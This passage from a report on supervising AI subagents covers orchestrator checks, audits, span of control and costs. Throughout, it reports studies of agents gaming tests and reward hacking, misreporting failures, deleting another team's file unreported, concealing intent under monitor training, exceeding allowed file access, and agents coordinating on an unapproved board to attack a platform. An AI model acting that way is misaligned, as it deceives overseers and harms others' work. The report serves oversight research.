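| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is uncertain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The choice of subagent model clearly matters, and may sometimes matter more than the choice of check.

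In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. An orchestrator that measured only the free space would have counted this as a success. A wider outcome check that compared everything before and after the work would have found the missing file.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the task. Axios reports attempted cheating in 12.6% of runs by GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% of runs by Claude Mythos Preview on AISI's cybersecurity tests. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges and audited every trajectory. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, and excluding them lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. An orchestrator that checked only whether a subagent had submitted the right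 answer would have accepted the passes that involved cheating along with the legitimate ones.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on programming problems: hidden tests, a language model acting as judge, and a program that detects changes to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases. Hidden tests, which defenders of outcome checks would add because the subagent can't prepare for them, improved detection very little. They are still useful for rejecting bad code, but a failed test doesn't show whether the subagent cheated or made an honest mistake. That difference matters if the orchestrator has to decide whether to trust the same subagent again, though it may not if the only goal is working code.

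Reading the agent's reasoning catches many cheats but not all. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72% of the cheating episodes included a written rationale, often one that presented the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. The other 28% did not, and AISI also found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Checking what the subagent did is therefore more reliable than relying on its reasoning to reveal the cheating.

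It may be easier to remove opportunities to cheat than to catch cheating. Simple changes that made Thaman's test environments harder to exploit reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without lowering the success rate. Those figures imply a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. In the invoice repair, the equivalent is to keep the original tests where no subagent can change them. But some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, so a subagent that is honest on easy work may still cheat when it gets stuck.

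### Comparing one subagent's story with another's

An orchestrator with several subagents can also look for contradictions between their reports. Anthropic tested how well Claude models do this in an experiment published in August 2026. In each episode, an agent makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it can't observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relies on four scripted scouts, whose reports overlap. For example, one might report the speed of a route that another has also seen. One of the four scouts lies at a fixed rate about facts that affect the decision, and nobody warns the agent that any scout might be unreliable.

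Anthropic compared the agents with two simple policies. One trusts every scout and averages their reports, and the other ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. As the dishonest scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept making the right choice about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better, but they still had to work out themselves that a scout was lying.

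The method is useful to an orchestrator because it needs only the reports, but it works only if those reports cover some of the same work. The five subagents in the repair project work on different parts of the code, so no other report would contradict the claim that the invoice code works. The orchestrator would have to give two subagents the same assignment and pay for both. Even then, their reports would reveal a mistake only if the two subagents didn't both make it. In the experiment, three of the four scouts always told the truth, which made the liar much easier to identify than in a team where several members might be wrong.

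A more suspicious orchestrator isn't always better. In Anthropic's experiment on group decisions, agents decided by majority vote, and most groups of four overlooked the decisive facts that only one member knew. Anthropic ran 400 decisions for each model. It compares the result to research on human groups, in which people either never mention what only they know or drop it once the others agree.

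The two experiments call for opposite responses to an agent that disagrees with the others. Among the scouts, the one whose report disagrees with the rest is usually lying, but in the groups of four, an agent whose evidence points to a different answer may hold the fact that settles the question. An orchestrator that always sides with the majority would do well in the first experiment and badly in the second. Making it more or less trusting in general would fix one problem but worsen the other.

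People deal with this by making trust conditional. Anthropic's examples include courts, which discount the testimony of interested parties but protect a lone witness. An orchestrator can similarly ask a dissenting subagent for evidence instead of counting votes. If one subagent reports that a supplier has gone bankrupt and three others recommend the supplier, their reports alone can't settle the disagreement. The orchestrator can settle it by opening the court record that the dissenter cites and checking the small part of the dissenter's log that shows whether it read the record.

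An orchestrator also has an advantage over a committee of equals because it can collect every fact before anyone proposes an answer. But this works only if subagents report their unusual findings, and LangChain warns that they often leave findings out.

### Harm that no single subagent reveals

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude for a cyber espionage campaign. Anderson explains in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the group had Claude split the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, then gave them to other Claude agents. Monitoring that judged each agent separately missed the campaign's purpose.

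In this case, each subagent could carry out a plausible assignment and report on it truthfully. The orchestrating side knew what the parts were for, but the company providing the model did not. An honest orchestrator would be well placed to notice such a pattern because it writes all the assignments, but it can't be the safeguard if it, or the person directing it, is the source of the harm. Catching the harm then requires a separate monitor with access to the whole team's assignments and actions.

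Agents can also work together in ways nobody planned. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, according to Faisal. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anderson cites one agent that reasoned it should continue because its peers were doing the same. Someone reading one trajectory at a time could have seen individual agents misbehaving, but not how far the behaviour had spread or how the agents were helping one another. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests, so the incident doesn't show whether that monitoring would have worked.

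*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this kind of spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test.

When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's attempt, which the record nearly always marked as rejected.

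That reviewer was about as accurate as any orchestrator is likely to be, but the behaviour still spread because others could read the rejected work. This is less likely when subagents have separate copies of a project. If they share a folder, the orchestrator should also remove the work it rejects.

Warnings also reduced cheating. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 when an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after a second warning. An orchestrator that discovers a bad test can send a similar warning to all its subagents at once.

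Models differed greatly here too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, so the rates may not apply to other kinds of work.

### Random audits

An orchestrator that can't read every trajectory can read a small random sample. Random audits give every report the same chance of being checked closely, including those that raise no suspicion and might not set off a check with a fixed trigger.

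Economists apply the same idea to tax evasion and fare dodging. A person who cares only about the expected payoff will be honest if:

audit probability × penalty > gain from misreporting

The penalty means everything the person loses if the audit exposes them, including the gain. If an inspector checks one passenger in 20 and a ticket costs £3, the penalty has to be more than £60 to deter fare dodging. An orchestrator that audits one report in ten would need a penalty more than ten times the gain, or more than 12.5 times if its auditor recognises only 80% of the false reports it reads.

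An auditor may be much less reliable than that. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its transcript-reading tool reported, but warned that the tool could have missed others. According to Kouremetis, NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, a tiny fraction of the rate Kouremetis's own audit found. The two reviews covered different models and counted differently, so the gap doesn't measure how much NIST missed. But it does show that a low rate can depend as much on how the audit was done as on how often the agents cheated.

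The inequality also assumes that the subagent expects to suffer the penalty. A subagent in a live run has little at stake, and Anthropic notes that agents have "no reputation to lose". The orchestrator can reject its work or shut it down, but its run was about to end anyway. The next subagent will use the same underlying model but start with a fresh context, so it won't remember what happened.

A written threat can still have some effect, because models are trained to respond to instructions. The strictest prompt that Kouremetis tried listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four of the 22 models cheated more. The experiment doesn't show whether the threat or the clearer rules made the difference. DecepEval's warnings about failure and replacement, however, increased deception, since they gave agents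 more reason to hide a failure. If an orchestrator uses threats at all, it should threaten penalties for false reports, not for unsuccessful work.

Training can impose an actual penalty for false reports. Suppose a model in training scores 1 for a report the grader accepts and 0 for an honest admission of failure. The grader audits one report in ten and gives any false report it catches a 0. False reports then score 0.9 on average, so training strongly favours them over honest admissions of failure. To reverse this, a caught false report would have to score below −9.

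Developers could instead reduce the gain from lying. If an honest admission of failure scores 0.5, a score below −4 for a detected lie is enough. But a model may then learn to give up early for the 0.5, so training also has to reward real success much more than admitting failure.

During a live run, random audits are better at measuring dishonesty than at preventing it. If 20 of 1,000 reports are false and the orchestrator audits 100 at random, it will find about two and miss the other 18. It has a 12% chance of finding none. But if 100 audits find no false reports, the developer can be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of all reports are false, provided the auditor would recognise a false one. The developer can use this estimate to choose a more honest model or to decide which subagents need closer checks.

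A late audit may not undo the effects of a false report. When Vaid noted in the shared record that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%.

### When checks become part of training

Training against misreporting can also make it harder to find. Baker and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Vaid, found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to cheat. Judging only outcomes doesn't avoid this problem, since concealment also appeared in a 2026 study, cited by Vaid, in which training penalised only the model's final actions.

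Anderson argues that adding another model as a grader won't solve the problem either. As long as a bad behaviour tends to earn a high reward, training will favour subtler versions of it. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution to the team might help train better subagents, but it could also encourage them to exaggerate what they did, which would make their reports less trustworthy.

This is a reason to keep at least one check out of training. If a program or model audits trajectories but its verdicts never affect the reward, training doesn't directly push subagents to hide from it, so its findings remain a better measure of their honesty. When it finds cheating, the developer can fix the task that rewarded the behaviour instead of penalising the signs that revealed it. This separation is hard to maintain completely, because a developer who keeps discarding versions of a model until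 one passes the audit is also selecting for models that the audit can't catch.

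## What each design costs and how many subagents one orchestrator can supervise

Every check uses tokens and time, including an audit whose results are kept out of training. An orchestrator with a fixed budget has to divide it between checking and the work itself, and each additional subagent adds more to check.

### Checking five subagents

In the repair project, five subagents take 20 steps each, for a total of 100 steps. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of containing a mistake, mistakes are independent, and any uncorrected mistake spoils the result. The success rate without checking is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. This is almost the same as in the earlier calculation for one subagent with a 5% error rate, because the project has a lower error rate but more steps.

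If each step is checked, and the check catches 80% of mistakes so they can be repaired immediately, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.2% per step. Over 100 steps, this raises the success rate to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 81.9%, but requires 100 checks.

In an outcome check, the orchestrator examines each subagent's finished work. A subagent completes 20 steps without a mistake 81.8% of the time. If the check rejects 80% of bad results, the orchestrator accepts 85.4% of runs, and 95.74% of those are good. It sends the rest back to be redone from the start. Getting five accepted results takes an average of 5.9 runs and 5.9 checks, and all five are good 80.4% of the time.

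| Design | All five parts correct | Checks | Steps repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 36.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Step checks that catch 80% | 81.9% | 100 | About 1 |
| Outcome checks that catch 80% | 80.4% | 5.9 | About 17 |
| Outcome checks that catch 40% | 53.4% | 5.4 | About 8 |

Step checks that catch only 40% of mistakes give 54.8%, which is close to the result for equally weak outcome checks. In this example, the quality of the final project depends mostly on how many mistakes the checker catches and hardly at all on when it checks. Real checkers may be much better at judging steps than outcomes, or the reverse, and the measured detection rates suggest 80% is optimistic for honest mistakes in single steps.

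Outcome checks waste about 16 more steps of work than step checks, because the orchestrator throws away a whole run to remove one mistake, but step checks need 100 inspections. If a test suite makes the outcome check almost free, step checks are cheaper only if each one costs less than about a sixth of the step it examines. If judging an outcome takes an expert model a long time, each step check can cost more than that and still be worthwhile.

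A rejected run can be cheap. Carlini's compiler project cost about $10 per session on average, so throwing away one session would have mattered far less than throwing away several days of simulation in a drug discovery project.

Checking both steps and outcomes gives a success rate of 96.0% if each kind of check catches 80% of mistakes and the two don't tend to miss the same ones. The orchestrator then runs about 103 step checks and five outcome checks.

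### The cost of false alarms

The figures so far are for a checker that never flags a good step. If it wrongly flags 5% of good steps, then over 100 steps it raises about five false alarms and catches 0.8 real mistakes on average, so only about one alarm in seven is correct.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after each one. If the subagent only has to repeat the step, the five false alarms add about five steps. If it has to start over, it needs an average of 36 steps to complete 20 in a row without an alarm. If each alarm calls a person, 64% of subagents will call someone at least once because of a false alarm.

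Claude Code uses the response that adds the least work. When its classifier blocks an action, Anthropic has the agent look for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, the software calls in a person, or ends the run if nobody is available. At the classifier's measured false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach 20 blocks from false alarms alone after about 5,000 harmless actions, compared with 400 if the rate were 5%.

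Outcome checks also produce false alarms. If the orchestrator wrongly rejects 5% of good results, the average number of runs rises from 5.9 to 6.1, which adds about six steps. The step checker's false alarms add a similar number of steps when each one causes a single retry. The outcome checker produces far fewer false alarms, but each one wastes 20 steps.

### Reading the same steps again

A checker often needs to see earlier steps to judge the latest one, for example to notice that a subagent is repeating a failed command. The simplest solution is to give it the whole trajectory so far at every step, but then it rereads all the earlier steps each time, and the total number of tokens it processes grows quickly.

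If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the checker reads 1,000 tokens after the first step, 2,000 after the second, and so on. After *T* steps it has read:

1,000 × *T* × (*T* + 1) / 2

For 20 steps, this comes to 210,000 tokens per subagent, compared with 20,000 for reading the finished trajectory once. For all five subagents, the totals are 1,050,000 and 100,000 tokens. The gap widens with longer assignments. Over 100 steps, the checker reads 5,050,000 tokens per subagent instead of 100,000.

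Caching reduces this cost but doesn't eliminate it. A model computes intermediate values for each token it reads, and the provider can store them. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the model can reuse the stored values and process only what is new. Of the 210,000 tokens, 20,000 are new and 190,000 are repeats. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, the total is equivalent to 39,000 new tokens, about twice the cost of a single reading. Over 100 steps, the total is nearly six times the cost of a single reading.

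The saving disappears if the beginning of the text changes, for example when the software shortens old observations. A checker that runs on a different model from the subagent can't use the subagent's stored values, so it has to process each new step itself.

Claude Code's classifier saves money by producing only one token in its quick first pass. When an action needs the slower second pass, that pass reads the same text apart from the final instruction, so almost all of it comes from the cache. Anthropic also leaves out tool results and the agent's explanations, which gives the classifier less to read. If tool calls made up a tenth of a trajectory, rereading them at every step would use 21,000 tokens, about as many as reading the whole trajectory once. But without the tool results, the classifier would miss a subagent that misread a tool's output.

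Having the model assess its own work takes even less compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Because the conversation is already in the cache, the assessment adds only the instruction and a few tokens of output. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

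That system looks for people misusing Claude, so it doesn't show that a subagent can find its own mistakes. A subagent assessing its own work would have all the misunderstandings it had while doing the work, and it would see its own explanations.

Agents that do the work also use more tokens as a task goes on, because they reread their history at every step. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model that used tools directly with an orchestrator that sent the tool calls to subagents and kept a compact summary of the results. When both used explicit reasoning, the direct version used 19,500 tokens per question, and the summary cut this by 43%. SupervisorAgent also saved tokens by shortening what its agents read. A checker that works from a summary uses fewer tokens too, but it can find only the mistakes visible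 in the summary.

### Graicunas and the span of control

Managers had to decide how many people to supervise long before anyone had to pay for tokens. The number of subordinates who report directly to one manager is the manager's span of control. In 1933, the management consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to show mathematically why it should be small. He argued that a manager has to keep track of relationships as well as individuals, and he counted three kinds. For *n* subordinates, there are:

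- *n* direct relationships between the manager and each subordinate
- *n*(*n* − 1) cross relationships, in which one subordinate deals with another
- *n*(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) group relationships, in which the manager deals with one subordinate in the presence of some combination of the others

For *n* subordinates, the total is *n*(2ⁿ⁻¹ + *n* − 1) relationships. Five subordinates give 5 + 20 + 75 = 100, six give 222, and ten give 5,210. Graicunas concluded that a manager should have no more than four or five subordinates.

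The formula counts every relationship that could exist and gives each the same weight, whether or not the work requires it. The economist Herbert Simon objected that advice to keep spans small conflicts with the equally common advice to keep the number of management levels small, because smaller spans require more levels. Later writers found no single best number. In 1951, Ralph Davis suggested three to eight subordinates for senior managers but up to 30 for supervisors of physical work. Spans can also be wider when subordinates do similar jobs or need little help.

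The formula fits subagents even less well. Those with separate context windows usually can't exchange messages, so most of Graicunas's relationships don't exist. But the subagents' results can still conflict, and checking every pair would take the orchestrator 10 comparisons for five subagents and 498,501 for 999. Shared tests avoid most of these comparisons, because a test of the combined project can reveal a conflict without a check of each pair.

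### Adding a layer of managers

An orchestrator with too many subagents to supervise can appoint other agents to help. *The Code Agent Orchestra* describes a parent agent that gives a "feature lead" a task such as building a search feature. The feature lead divides the work among its own subagents, and the parent never sees the details.

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson assumed that only part of what a manager intends survives each level down such a hierarchy. If the share that survives each level is *a*, then *aᴸ* is left after *L* levels, so 90% per level leaves 73% after three. Williamson also assumed that each manager supervises a fixed number of people, so a larger firm needed more levels, and the accumulated "control loss" eventually made further growth unprofitable.

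Michael Keren and David Levhari's *The Optimum Span of Control* (1979) models a firm that chooses how many subordinates each manager has. With more subordinates per manager, the firm has fewer managers to pay, but each manager takes longer to coordinate them, which delays decisions.

The table applies both ideas to 1,000 subagents. It assumes that a supervisor needs one minute to read each report, that supervisors at the same level work in parallel, and that each level passes on 95% of the important information it receives.

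| Arrangement | Supervising agents | Minutes until the lead has read everything | Information that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lead over 1,000 subagents | 1 | 1,000 | 95% |
| One lead over 10 others, each over 100 subagents | 11 | 110 | 90% |
| One lead over 100 others, each over 10 subagents | 101 | 110 | 90% |
| Three levels with spans of 10 | 111 | 30 | 86% |

The designs in the two middle rows take equally long, but one needs nine times as many supervisors as the other. This is why the best spans in Keren and Levhari's model are wider near the bottom of a hierarchy, where widening them removes the most supervisors.

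Control loss may be less of a problem for agents than for people. A written summary can lose information at every level, but the software can save every trajectory, so a lead that doubts a summary can have someone open the original record. A program can also test each subagent's work and write the result where the lead can read it, so no intermediate agent has to retell it.

### Finite context instead of fatigue

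An orchestrator's main limit is its context window. Agents don't get tired, so it can check its thousandth result as carefully as its first if it starts with a fresh context each time. It can start more checkers when there is too much to read and stop them when they are no longer needed.

Suppose an orchestrator has 200,000 tokens of context. Ten trajectories of 20,000 tokens would fill it, leaving no room for planning. The same window could hold 400 reports of 500 tokens, or 20,000 test results of 10 tokens each. The number of subagents an orchestrator can supervise therefore depends on what it reads about each one. In practice the limits are lower, since models do worse as their context fills with less relevant material.

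Checking speed also limits how many subagents one checker can supervise. If each subagent takes a step every 30 seconds and checking a step takes five seconds, one checker can keep up with six subagents. If each subagent works for ten minutes and the checker spends one minute reviewing only the finished work, it can keep up with ten. A test program that finishes in five seconds could check the work of 120. Adding checkers removes this limit but not the cost of checking.

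A group of agents can create a bottleneck even without an official orchestrator. In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 agents spent three hours trying to build a civilisation in Minecraft. An agent called Ada was first in the directory and became the leader, and the others began to message it for approvals. The agents sent about 5,900 messages, or roughly 33 a minute, so Ada would have had less than two seconds for each one if all of them had gone through it.

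### What orchestrators find difficult

Two benchmarks from 2026 tested how well different models manage a team of subagents. Neither varied how closely the orchestrator supervised, but both show where money and effort are wasted.

*SwarmBench* gave ten orchestrators the same pool of subagent models and 400 problems of eight types. The orchestrators couldn't use tools or see all the material themselves, so they had to delegate. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5. A language model also rated how well each orchestrator divided the work, assigned it and combined the results. Combining the results, which requires noticing when two reports disagree or one is missing something, consistently received the lowest ratings.

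Spending more improved results in mathematics and in a file-downloading task, but often not elsewhere. Qwen3-30B, a small, cheap model, often cost more overall than its much larger relative and did worse, because weak orchestrators needed more exchanges and repeated work.

Xiong, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *ClawArena-Team*, tested 12 managers on 41 projects in fields such as law, medicine and engineering. All the managers used the same subagents, and programs checked the results of 258 tasks. The overall score is:

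score = share of tasks completed × average of four management measures

The management measures cover whether subagents used the tools they received, whether agents with read-only jobs received only read-only tools, what share of the available files each subagent opened, and whether the manager sent images and audio to models that could process them.

| Manager | Tasks completed | Overall score | Cost of the manager |
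|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4% | 60.0% | $92.80 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.8% | 53.8% | $23.70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 51.0% | $43.30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.9% | 46.4% | $1.70 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 34.5% | 15.3% | $0.80 |

Costs varied more than a hundredfold across managers, while scores varied less than fourfold. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheap partly because its provider steeply discounts cached tokens. Claude Fable 5 completed 40 more tasks than DeepSeek V4 Pro for an extra $91, or about $2.30 per additional task, which could be worth the money for a legal review but not for sorting files. These costs exclude the subagents, which ran on the researchers' own machines, and each manager did the benchmark only once.

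The managers' main weakness was giving subagents too much access. Under every manager, subagents opened on average less than half of the files available to them, and the extra access didn't help them complete more tasks. Unnecessary access makes supervision harder, because a careless subagent can damage more and there is more to compare in an outcome check. DeepSeek V4 Pro was a cheap manager, but its subagents tried to open forbidden files an average of 5.78 times each, compared with 0.48 for GPT-5.5's.

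### Teams of 10 to 80 agents

To test what happens when a team grows, Anthropic asked groups of between 10 and 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic measured what share of the agents' proposed code changes made it into the main version of the project.

That share fell as the teams grew, steeply with the older models. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but most were never merged. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly because they rarely edited one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents had a high merge rate while really sharing code.

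In some runs, Anthropic appointed one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. In others, Anthropic told the agents what kinds of teams to form. Neither approach made much difference, and all the games were bad. Giving an agent authority evidently doesn't make it a useful supervisor. The experiment didn't test a leader that had to approve each change, or one with a reliable way to judge the game. A program can confirm that a game runs, but not that it is fun.

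Larger teams did better when their members could work separately. In another experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter decided whether each flaw was real and new. With Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working alone on assigned sections of code found 21 using 6.5 million.

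This comes to about 100,000 tokens per flaw for the team and 310,000 for the separate agents. But about half of the flaws the team found were in places where the separate agents weren't supposed to look. When Anthropic counted only the code that both groups searched, the team used a similar number of tokens per flaw to the separate agents, even with peer review and arbitration. The team also organised its search differently, so the experiment doesn't show how many tokens the reviews used or what they contributed.

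### One lead and 999 helpers

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger team that Anthropic ran in November 2026. Its 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The lead's instructions were to divide the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers' instructions were to expect work from the lead and ask it about anything unclear.

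The work went as follows:

1. The team received 60 statements to prove, which were the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it. It also received definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the usual approach and 47 results from an earlier proof.
2. Agents claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in a shared database.
3. Each agent wrote its proofs in Lean, the proof checker, inside its own sandbox with no internet access.
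4. Before any command or file edit ran, a classifier checked it. A separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions afterwards.
5. When an agent submitted a proof to the shared repository, a grader checked it.

This design checks the mathematics by outcome and safety step by step, and the lead does neither check. Nobody has to judge whether a helper chose a sensible route to a proof, because Lean rejects invalid proofs. Lean can't detect an agent trying to break out of its sandbox, so the classifier and the monitor check for that. In Ouchi's terms, the supervisor can measure the result, which leaves the lead free to plan.

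The lead couldn't have read all of the team's output, because it came to about two billion tokens, enough to fill a 200,000-token context window 10,000 times. By Graicunas's formula, the number of relationships for a manager with 999 subordinates is 304 digits long.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that an earlier team of dozens of agents wrote the first proof in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents also checked one another's statements. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform that showed how each statement depended on smaller ones and which pieces were ready to work on. The November team replaced this platform with an ordinary database, used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

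The two runs aren't a fair test of team size because the second team had a newer model and started with results from the first. Martin calls it a toy experiment, and Anthropic didn't compare it with a team of 100 or with a lead that read its helpers' work. Hardware was also a limit. When agents shared one machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

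The run shows that one orchestrator can direct 999 subagents when a program can check every result and other systems monitor every action. Few tasks have a checker as reliable as Lean. If the checker had missed one bad proof in five, a larger team would have produced more bad proofs for someone to find.

### How much a person can approve

The limits are much tighter when a person does the checking. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and paid less attention to each request as the number grew.

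In the earlier study with planted commands, testers became less likely to refuse as a session went on. This is stronger evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, which is expected when most requests are harmless. A person's detection rate therefore falls as the number of checks rises, but the calculation for the five subagents assumed that it stayed at 80%.

A person cannot approve every action that a large team of agents takes. If each of the 1,000 agents in the Fermat run had taken one action a minute, they would have taken about 1.7 million actions in total. Approving them at ten seconds each would have required about 4,800 hours.

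Restricting what agents can do reduces the number of approval decisions. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that allowed it to edit files in the project but blocked network access by default, permission requests fell by 84%. With an orchestrator, the same reduction would leave the person more attention for each request. But this sandbox wouldn't stop a subagent from deleting a test inside the project.

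Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to prefer to watch for trouble rather than approve each step. Anthropic warns that this kind of monitoring requires the skill and attention to notice when an agent goes off course, and that it is much less likely to work with several agents at once.

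### Using fewer subagents

An orchestrator can also reduce the work of supervision by delegating less. Every subagent needs an assignment, has to learn about the project and produces another report to check.

Suppose each of the five subagents in the repair project spends five of its 20 steps reading the same files. A single agent could read them once and finish the job in 80 steps instead of 100. Without checks, its chance of success would be 44.8%, compared with 36.6% for the team.

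If the orchestrator checks outcomes and catches 80% of bad results, the single agent succeeds 80.2% of the time and the team 80.4%. But the single agent takes an average of 143 steps, compared with the team's 117, because rejecting its work discards all 80 steps, while rejecting one subagent's work discards only 20. Smaller assignments take fewer steps to redo, as long as the orchestrator can check each part separately.

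The single agent also has to reread a longer history. At 1,000 tokens a step, reading its whole trajectory at every step would take 3.2 million tokens before caching, compared with 1.05 million for five subagents with separate contexts. If the parts of the job depend on one another, though, the subagents will need to exchange information, which will reduce this saving.

Experiments also suggest that the benefits of adding agents depend on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures with matched budgets. Additional agents helped when a task divided into separate parts, but they could make results much worse when each step depended on the last and required many tools. In *SwarmBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 working alone, but it did worse as an orchestrator on two of the eight tasks,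 downloading files and finding the causes of system failures.

Better planning can reduce the number of assignments an orchestrator makes. When Żywot and colleagues let their small orchestrator reason before it acted, it made an average of 1.1 tool calls per question instead of 2.7, and its accuracy on GAIA rose from 12.7% to 23.0%. The reasoning added only 0.6 seconds per question because the orchestrator made fewer calls. Giving the subagents the same ability added 6.1 seconds and improved accuracy much less.

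Żywot and colleagues also found that, once the orchestrator could reason, larger subagents made almost no difference on GAIA. This conflicts with the finding in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that strong subagents mattered more than a strong orchestrator. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Żywot and colleagues gave their subagents simple jobs, such as running a search or a short program. A developer choosing between a better orchestrator and better subagents would need to try both on the work the system will do.
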